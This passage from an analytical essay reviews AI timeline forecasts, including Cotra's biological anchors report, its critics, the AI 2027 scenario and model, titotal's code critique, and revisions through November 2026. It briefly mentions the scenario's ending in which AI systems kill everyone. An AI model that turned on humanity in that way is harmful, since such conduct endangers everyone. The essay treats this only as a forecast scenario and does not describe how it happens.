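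Two mistakes made the estimated pace of algorithmic progress too slow. The first was Cotra's adjustment to the measured 16 months. Removing it from the simplified calculation moves the date from 2044 to 2039, which accounts for about half of the ten years. The second was the measurement, which accounts for the other half. According to Alexander, later research found that the apparent pace differs by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while developers of leading models were working on hard tasks.

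The newer estimate is also uncertain, since Epoch AI's interval for the halving time ran from 2 to 22 months. At 22 months, the medium-horizon date is 2041. At 2 months, it falls before 2025, so either that pace or the brain comparison must be wrong. Even 22 months is faster than Cotra assumed, so it is fairly clear that this assumption made the date too late, but the data don't justify treating 2034 as the corrected date.

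Some of the other errors cancelled out. In 2022 Cotra concluded that a dollar had bought almost ten times as much computation in 2020 as the report assumed, which makes the date about three years earlier. In the same year, DeepMind's Chinchilla results overturned the scaling law the report had used. Under the new law, a model 10,000 times as large as GPT-3 needs 10,000 times as much data instead of about 1,600 times, which makes the date about three years later. The discovery made training more efficient, but it delays the forecast date because the report's method fixes the model's size by comparison with the brain.

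### Cotra's revision of 2022

Two years after the report, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) moved the median to about 2040 and raised the probability by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Cotra had originally pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. The main reason for the change was that Cotra now thought a model that could automate most AI research would be enough, since that would quickly produce the rest. This also made short horizons more plausible. A smaller reason was that progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters expected.

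Faster algorithmic progress was not among the main reasons for the revision, although a reader of the update asked whether Cotra still used 2.5 years when newer data suggested about one. Another reader, commenting on Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, cited the revision to dispute Alexander's view that a single wrong input ruined the forecast. This objection has merit. The rate of algorithmic progress explains most of the gap between projected and measured growth, but the date also depends on what counts as transformative, which Cotra changed by judgment. An author with many adjustable inputs can arrive at a comfortable date without meaning to. Cotra acknowledged an incentive to revise too slowly, because a large change would make the earlier forecast look less reasonable.

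### Whether brains have anything to do with it

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it was unsound to estimate the date of advanced AI from the human brain or evolution. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) begins with Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in about 2010, when supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's computing power. Supercomputers reached that level in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building intelligence, and how much computing power they need given what they know. Moravec could extrapolate the available computing power but knew almost nothing about how much would be needed.

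Cotra argued that Moravec went wrong by counting only the computation needed to run a model and leaving out the far larger amount needed to train it. Yudkowsky replied that the problem was more basic. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts, because brains and computer chips use energy in completely different ways. He saw no reason to think they use computation in similar ways.

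He also objected to assuming that new ideas reduce the computation needed at a steady rate. He calculated that Cotra's rate implied researchers in 2006 could have matched the AI of 2021 with about 50 times as much computing power, when in fact they wouldn't have known how. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had helped with the report, replied with an example from chess. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used, whereas better hardware had cut the cost of winning by far more than 1,000 times. Hardware therefore seemed to matter more. But Christiano conceded that better programs mattered more for reaching the chess level of 2015, because the old programs could not realistically have reached it on any hardware.

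The concession matters because Hernandez and Brown, like the 1995 comparison, measured progress by how little computation new methods needed to repeat an old result. Such a measurement can badly understate what new methods make possible, which is what developers care about. Yudkowsky was therefore right about a weakness that later proved serious, though his argument was broader.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, defended the report but made more modest claims for it. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, he accepted that the method's many assumptions make it less reliable. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but argued that the method is still useful because it limits the range of plausible dates. He reasoned that training one enormous model is a crude way to build AI, so the year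 when that becomes affordable should be a rough latest date. This defence fits awkwardly with the published probabilities, because if 2052 was meant as a latest date, the chance of a later arrival should have been much smaller than 50%.

Others defended the framework because people could correct it. One reader of Cotra's announcement compared the framework to a climate model and recommended that everyone derive their dates from some version of it. For example, someone who thought data was the real bottleneck could enter a trend for data instead. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version, the result was 2030.

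Alexander judged in 2026 that progress still came mostly from more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed, rather than from the kind of new approach Yudkowsky expected. He considered the reasoning models of 2024 too small a change to count as one. That is debatable, since OpenAI's o3 far outscored GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss. Yudkowsky also argued that the report's dates were too late, and he looks right about that so far.

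### What the numbers added

The projection half of the report does well on the four conditions for research on something that does not exist yet. Cotra measured or cited real trends and published a method that others could repeat. Five years of data showed that the rate it used for algorithmic progress was wrong, long before the report's median date. The biological half is mostly speculation. Its argument linking the brain to a training budget is explicit, but until someone builds transformative AI, it is hard to see what observation could show that a medium horizon deserved 30% of the weight and evolution 10%.

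In December 2025, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) reopened the dispute by asking whether Open Philanthropy's belief that advanced AI was 30 years away had determined its funding. A commenter who had overseen the foundation's AI work until 2022 replied that a chance of at least 10% by 2036 had been enough to justify urgent action, and that he had also planned for advanced AI arriving in only three, five or ten years. If so, the small probability of an early date affected decisions more than the median did, and a single guess of "about 2050" would have omitted that probability.

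Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had made a not very serious even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030. The commenter estimated that Yudkowsky's dates would prove closer than Cotra's if AI capable of killing everyone arrived before 2037, and less accurate if it arrived later. Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" is better than saying many wrong things, and that he had named the direction of the error only because people asked.

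Despite all the calculation, Cotra's median was no more accurate than a plain guess. Forecasters on Metaculus also had a median of 2052 when Alexander looked, though some may have read the report, and the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 had said 2061. But a survey can't show which belief made its answer too late, and respondents who change their minds can only give another date. Hobbhahn, Davidson and Crox could each change particular numbers in Cotra's calculation and explain why, so anyone can inspect the reasons their dates of 2036, 2043 and 2030 differ.

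## The AI 2027 forecasts and their revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published five years after Cotra's report, presents its forecast as a story. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over programming, then AI research, and far surpass people in 2027. The story has two endings, one in which developers keep racing and AI kills everyone, and one in which they slow down and humanity survives. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks.

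The AI 2027 team also published a model of when AI would automate programming. They have since revised the model and their own forecasts several times, usually giving detailed reasons, so outsiders can see which changes came from new measurements and which from new opinions.

### How the authors chose 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, wrote a similar story in 2021 called "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says it reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. This assessment is not independent, since Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, co-wrote AI 2027. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the 2021 story. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, another co-author, explained that the group knew of no good scenario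 that tried to follow events all the way through.

The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on measured trends, war games and comments from experts, but they chose the date for AGI first. One of them later recalled that the group had picked 2027 because it was that author's own median, which rested on general arguments and a crude early version of the model.

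In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely, and that their medians were somewhat later. These are compatible because a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still put most of the probability after it. Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028, largely because of the model, and Lifland's median for the automation of programming was 2030.

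### Two ways to reach a superhuman coder

The model estimates when a "superhuman coder" will exist. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes this as an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

The first method extrapolates METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate. The forecasters started in 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They then had to decide what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years of work, and a second forecaster chose a month and a half.

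They also had to choose the shape of the curve. They gave about 40% probability to a constant doubling time and about as much to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings on the second curve take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

months. The table applies both curves to the two targets, with 167 working hours to a month. The last row replaces the 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, a test that a Reddit user ran on the full model.

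| Start | Target | Doublings | Wait if the doubling time is constant | Wait if each doubling is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 46 | 206 months | 45 months |

On the accelerating curve, the starting point and the target have little effect on the wait. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the wait can never exceed T/0.1, which is 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite at that point, whatever its starting value.

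The model also speeds up every curve to account for AI helping AI researchers, so progress accelerates even in the version with a "constant" doubling time.

The AI 2027 forecasters preferred their second method, called "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI will match the best human experts on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. It then extends the time horizon to tasks of about a month that have clear instructions, automatic tests and a limited amount of code. Real projects are bigger and messier, so the method adds several gaps, each the number of months AI will need to overcome one of these differences. The central estimates for the gaps, all based on judgment, add up to about 24 months, compared with about 18 for the time horizon step.

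### What titotal found in the code

titotal, the blogger who wrote about extinction estimates, is a computational physicist. In mid-2025 titotal went through the model's code and published a long critique of it, mainly of the accelerating curve. The authors had fixed the reduction at exactly 10% per doubling, with no uncertainty, although the result depends heavily on it. They had not tested the curve on past data, and one of their arguments for it pointed the wrong way. They had argued that companies now release models sooner after finishing them than they used to. If so, the older models existed well before their release dates, and progress since then has been slower than the dates suggest.

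titotal also ran the formula for AI's help with research backwards, as a simple hindcast. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022. One of the two forecasters had estimated in the same document that AI tools had sped up progress in algorithms by only 3% to 30%.

Another complaint was that the forecasters used opinions where they had data. An S-shaped curve they had fitted to past RE-Bench scores gave a date between early 2026 and early 2027 for AI to match the best experts. For the simulation, they instead used ranges they chose themselves. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and his colleague's from August 2025 to November 2026. Even the fitted curve depended on a large assumption, that scores would level off a third above the best human performance. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the curve was already close to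 that ceiling and never reached expert level.

The authors shared a graph to illustrate their forecast, but it did not come from the model. Lifland compared it with simulations in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, and agreed that the graph did not represent them.

titotal finished with six curves that arguably fit METR's data, if one accepts plausible reasons for ignoring some of the points. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. titotal endorsed none of them, and concluded that people should not base life decisions on a model of this quality.

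### The defence of a "least bad" model

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of the corrections and paid titotal $500 for them. They first wrote that the critique would not significantly move their overall median, but Lifland later withdrew that statement. According to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, fixing the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the first method's median, with Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029, a delay of more than two years without any news about AI. Lifland's updated models still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at roughly 25% to 40%.

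Lifland still strongly favors adjusting a fitted result by intuition when the forecaster knows something that the data leave out. For example, titotal's fit to the RE-Bench scores levelled off at about 0.5, but METR's reference solutions score 1.0, so Lifland was right to reject that fit. However, a reader who sees a fitted curve will assume that the forecast uses it, and the authors agreed that they should have explained their adjustments more clearly. Lifland had hesitated to add a prominent warning about inputs set by judgment because he feared that some readers would then dismiss the model entirely. He admitted that this might be motivated reasoning.

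Lifland also argued that the model was the "least bad" one available. Publishing it showed people where the dates came from and let critics such as titotal improve it. He challenged others to build a better one. In its fuller response, the AI Futures Project added that the alternative to modeling is "vibes", and that using them with a model is better than relying on them alone.

That may be true, but a complicated model should also outperform a simple one. METR's straight line uses only a starting point, a doubling time and a target. titotal counted about nine inputs in the first method and about five more in the second, with 11 data points to check them against.

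Later data allow a rough test. The model starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, which matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which makes four doublings in 15 months. The accelerating curve takes 15.5 months for four doublings, which is closer than the 18 months for a constant doubling time of 4.5 months. But a constant doubling time of slightly under four months fits just as well. When Epoch AI tested rival curves on the logarithm of the time horizon, two separate straight lines did best, which favors one jump to a faster steady pace over a pace that keeps increasing.

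### Whether a story or an improvised model is evidence

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, the forum post whose author compared such reasoning to creationism, argues more broadly that stories, improvised models and evidence about other things are not evidence about future AI.

A detailed story can make an outcome feel likely, although each added detail makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. A detailed story can still be useful without being evidence, because people can check its dates and quantities long before the ending.

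An improvised model shows what follows from its assumptions, so it can't be stronger evidence than those assumptions. One reader of Lifland's reply complained that the authors seemed to have tuned the inputs until the results matched their intuitions. Another answered that the model was only meant to check that the scenario did not contradict known trends. But with a dozen adjustable inputs, almost any scenario would pass that check. Lifland agreed that having so many adjustable inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast, and that he had probably tuned them somewhat without intending to. Still, the model had led both him and Kokotajlo to change their dates, so its results were not just a restatement of their existing views.

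The charge that the forecasts rest on feeling goes too far when it excludes evidence from other cases, because every base rate comes from other cases. Such evidence is stronger when those cases closely resemble the one in question. METR's tasks are easier to check than much of AI research, so a month-long horizon on them is weak evidence that AI can run a research program for a month, though it can still change the probability.

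Mowshowitz accepts that the model had too little uncertainty in its inputs, but points out that adding more would make both very early and very late dates more likely. He thinks titotal held the authors to the standards of physics, when people have to make decisions about AI before any model meets them. *The practical value of flawed models* also praises the technical critique but finds titotal far too confident about the philosophical conclusion. titotal advised choosing plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty, which still requires a view about which outcomes are possible.

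### The revisions up to April 2026

The authors have changed their milestones as well as their dates. An automated coder is an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at nearly every cognitive task.

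| Date | Forecast | Before | After | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Superhuman coder, first method with Lifland's inputs | August 2027 | November 2029 | Corrections by critics |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding, new model | Old model's date | 3 to 5 years later | Smaller speedup from AI before full automation |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Faster growth of time horizons |
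| April 2026 | Automated coder, Lifland's median | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth of time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | | Slightly earlier | New inputs |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo's median | About the end of 2028 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, Lifland's median | About 2030 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

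The delay of three to five years in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the difference between a new model and an old one, so it doesn't show how far the authors' personal forecasts moved. Lifland, for example, had never fully trusted the old model, and had kept his own median at 2030 when the model gave December 2028. In January 2026 the group published a separate post to correct misunderstandings such as reading the delay as an equal change in personal forecasts.

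Much of the December delay came from a change to an input the authors set by judgment. They had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Eleven months later, METR's report suggested that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research far more than the authors had expected from the new model. If METR is right, they changed this input in the wrong direction.

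The changes in April 2026 had a firmer basis. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's revised task set and results for three new models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. If the doubling time stays constant, shortening it from 5.5 months to 4 cuts any remaining wait by 27%.

Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A threefold reduction means 1.6 fewer doublings, which take about six months at his new rate. His median moved by about a year and a half, so perhaps a third of the change came from his impression of one model. He may have been right to trust that impression, but nobody else can reproduce the adjustment he based on it.

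### The uplift formula of August 2026

By August the authors had lost some confidence in time horizons. They could not tell what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about whether the doublings would keep getting faster. They therefore added two other inputs to the model, how much AI raises programmers' productivity and the leading AI company's revenue.

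An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help at all. The simple version of the method assumes that the gain, uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. The wait is then

months = doubling time × log₂((target − 1) / (uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table varies these inputs and counts the months from mid-August 2026.

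| Present uplift | Doubling time | Target | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 9 months | May 2027 |

The choice of target affects the forecast least, which is an advantage over time horizons. The full model's central target is 32, and using it adds only four months. The present uplift matters much more, and programmers' self-reports and METR's experiments give different estimates of it. The values of 1.04 and 1.2 come from METR's second trial, which METR thought understated the speedup. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest possible figure. The value of 4 comes from Anthropic's staff survey.

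The doubling time also comes mostly from staff surveys. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain (uplift minus 1) grew from 0.25 to 3. That is 3.6 doublings, or one about every two months. Part of the rise came from Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually far above Anthropic's earlier trend. If its release had matched that trend, the doubling time would have been about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who felt the true figure was longer.

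The authors argue that exaggeration by staff barely affects the estimated doubling time unless the exaggeration has been growing. If the 1.25 was accurate but the 4 should have been 2, the gain doubled only twice, from 0.25 to 1. The same correction for Claude Mythos Preview gives a doubling time of about 6 months instead of 3.5. Research on self-reported uplift can't yet rule out that exaggeration has grown this way.

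The authors fitted a curve relating the leading AI company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the authors expected a slowdown and used fivefold to sevenfold growth. They then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder.

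### Three methods and one forecaster

Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him "basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the inputs and let the model calculate the results, rather than working them out in his head, and he took the agreement as a reason for slightly more confidence.

The three methods are less independent than they look. All three feed into the same larger model and use the same assumptions about future computing power, and one person supplied the uncertain inputs to each. Someone who already expects an automated coder in 2028 may find inputs that lead to that date more reasonable, even without calculating the result. The authors acknowledged that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift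 model before he set his.

How much the agreement is worth depends on the correlation between the methods' errors. Suppose each method has a typical error of 12 months. The typical error of their average is

12 × √((1 + 2ρ) / 3)

where ρ is the correlation. With independent errors ρ is 0, and averaging reduces the error to 7 months. If ρ is 0.8, it is still 11 months, and the second and third methods have added almost nothing.

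Comparing forecasters gives a hint about ρ. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model but got medians two years apart, and in August Lifland noted that the gap was still about as large. If changing the forecaster moves the date by two years and changing the method hardly moves it, the result depends mostly on the forecaster. A better test would give each method to a different person, who would choose the inputs without seeing the other results.

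### How the authors graded their scenario

The forecasters have also compared the scenario with events. In April 2026 they estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August they raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and how they combined them. They calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

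The 65% figure combines measures that differ widely. Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, objected that by the authors' own estimate uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level, and that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data center construction. One of the authors replied that revenue, which had been at 80% of the prediction, had since overtaken it. Both points are fair, but uplift bears more directly on whether AI will soon automate research. Part of the shortfall in uplift arose because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began.

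Grading one's own forecast involves judgment too. In August, Lifland and Kokotajlo removed some older predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. Their biggest miss was on how much attention the public would pay to AI. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey to measure it, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. A reader replied that the survey deserved more trust than their impression, because they mostly meet people who care about AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo had at least named the survey in advance, which made the miss visible.

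Some predictions about events also failed. In the story, China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 and gives them priority for computing power, but the authors accepted that this had apparently not happened. They had also predicted that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones, and the gap on the capabilities index was about four months.

### The revision of November 2026

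Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* five days after METR's report on Anthropic. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. From METR's figures, they calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, a speedup that came five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario.

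In August, the chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4% in Kokotajlo's version of the model, and even lower in the other, less aggressive versions. But the 1.7 figure depends on METR's judgments about the overall pace and AI's share of the change. If the overall figure were 1.3, which would not have surprised METR, and AI's share were the same, AI's own multiplier would be only about 1.2, below the 1.7 threshold in the forecast.

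The authors used several methods to turn the 1.7 into a date.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only simulated futures that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Steady improvement in AI's "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
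| Growth of self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from an unusual procedure. A speedup of 1.7 was very unlikely under the model, so its authors discarded the great majority of simulated futures and forecast from the few that matched that speedup. This is correct if the model is sound and one of its rarer futures has come true. If the model is wrong about how AI speeds up research, the remaining futures may be wrong in the same way. The authors investigated why the model had not predicted the speedup but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the futures to match a speedup of 1.2 in May, the forecast date moved later.

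Other forecasters moved less. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The original document had included numbers from the forecasting company FutureSearch, with a median of 2032, beside the authors' own. FutureSearch had earlier taken the behavior of AI companies as slight evidence for its view that such a takeoff would need much longer.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings and then became less comfortable with them, partly because METR had not ruled out extra computing power for experiments as a cause. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more experiments to run. If that computing power had grown to twice its trend level, it alone would account for a 1.24-fold speedup under Greenblatt's formula.

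Tadepalli also calculated that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. OpenAI had asked its researchers a similar question, and their median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. That implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times. This figure leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, but the researchers had to weigh a concrete loss, which may produce more careful answers than asking how many times faster AI makes them.

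His other objection concerns the last step of the forecast. METR studied AI research, and a system that excels at AI research might still need data from other fields before it could match the top experts there. METR's report contains no evidence about how long that would take, so someone who expected it to take decades has no reason to change that view.

### Whether a good forecaster's revisions can be predicted

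A forecaster who never revised would be ignoring new evidence, so a group that keeps moving its dates may still forecast well, though people often conclude that it can't. A revision is a fault if someone could have predicted it.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance today and knows that next month's news will raise this to 60% or lower it to 10%. If the two were equally likely, next month's probability would average 35%, and the forecaster should say 35% now. For 20% to be right, the bad news must come four times as often as the good:

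0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%

In general, the probability a forecaster gives today should equal the average of the probabilities they might give tomorrow. A good forecaster can therefore expect many small changes in one direction if rare, large changes in the other direction balance them. This rule applies to the probability of a fixed event and not exactly to a median date, but a median that moves in the same direction year after year is still suspicious.

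The AI 2027 forecasts moved later in 2025 and earlier three times in 2026. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time, so the pattern proves little. The milestones being forecast also changed. The revisions do rule out the simplest accusation, that the forecasters postpone the date whenever it gets close.

Forecasts can also be tested by how much they move. If a good forecaster starts at probability p, the squares of the later changes should add up, on average, to p × (1 − p) by the time the outcome is known. For a forecast that starts at 20%, the expected total is 0.16. If a forecaster goes from 20% to 60%, back to 15% and up to 55%, the total is already 0.52, and the forecaster is probably overreacting to news. The authors could let others run this test by publishing, at every update, their probability of a superhuman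 AI researcher before 2029. Kokotajlo's was 50% in August.

Forecasters sometimes change their dates without new information. In the comments on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster compared his dates with the authors', rechecked his numbers, and moved his dates later, adding that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

Mowshowitz's criticism of the November revisions is more serious. He thinks many forecasters should have made them months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving, and he asks what people had expected METR to find. If he is right, an observer could have predicted the direction of the change. Kokotajlo's figure of under 4% is some evidence that he, at least, didn't expect it. Tadepalli suspects the opposite error and calls the updates "suspiciously asymmetric". The next few revisions will help show who is right.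 If the authors reacted too strongly to METR, their dates will tend to move later again in 2027, and if they were too slow before, the dates may keep moving earlier.

### The case for very wide ranges

Forethought, a research organization, argues in *Broad Timelines* that forecasts of advanced AI should cover a very wide range of dates, because the evidence can't narrow them much. The uplift formula supports this. It gave dates from May 2027 to April 2030 when used with values that informed people defended in the same month, and that range assumes the formula is right.

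Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the 2026 updates, made this kind of adjustment in August. With Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, mainly because the model might be missing something. The size of the reduction was a guess, but leaving the figures alone would have assumed that the model was complete, and METR's report three months later suggested that it was not. The report pointed to earlier dates, however, while Halstead's adjustment had allowed only for later ones.

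A wide forecast range affects plans more than it affects the median. Mowshowitz warns against any plan that assumes AI will not transform the world in 2027, and against any plan that fails if it doesn't. Someone who prepared only for the median year could be unprepared if the change came earlier or later.

If an automated coder appears in 2028, a forecaster who gave that year a 30% chance will deserve more credit than one who spread the probability evenly over 50 years and gave it 2%. A wide range is appropriate only while nobody has the evidence to justify a narrower one.
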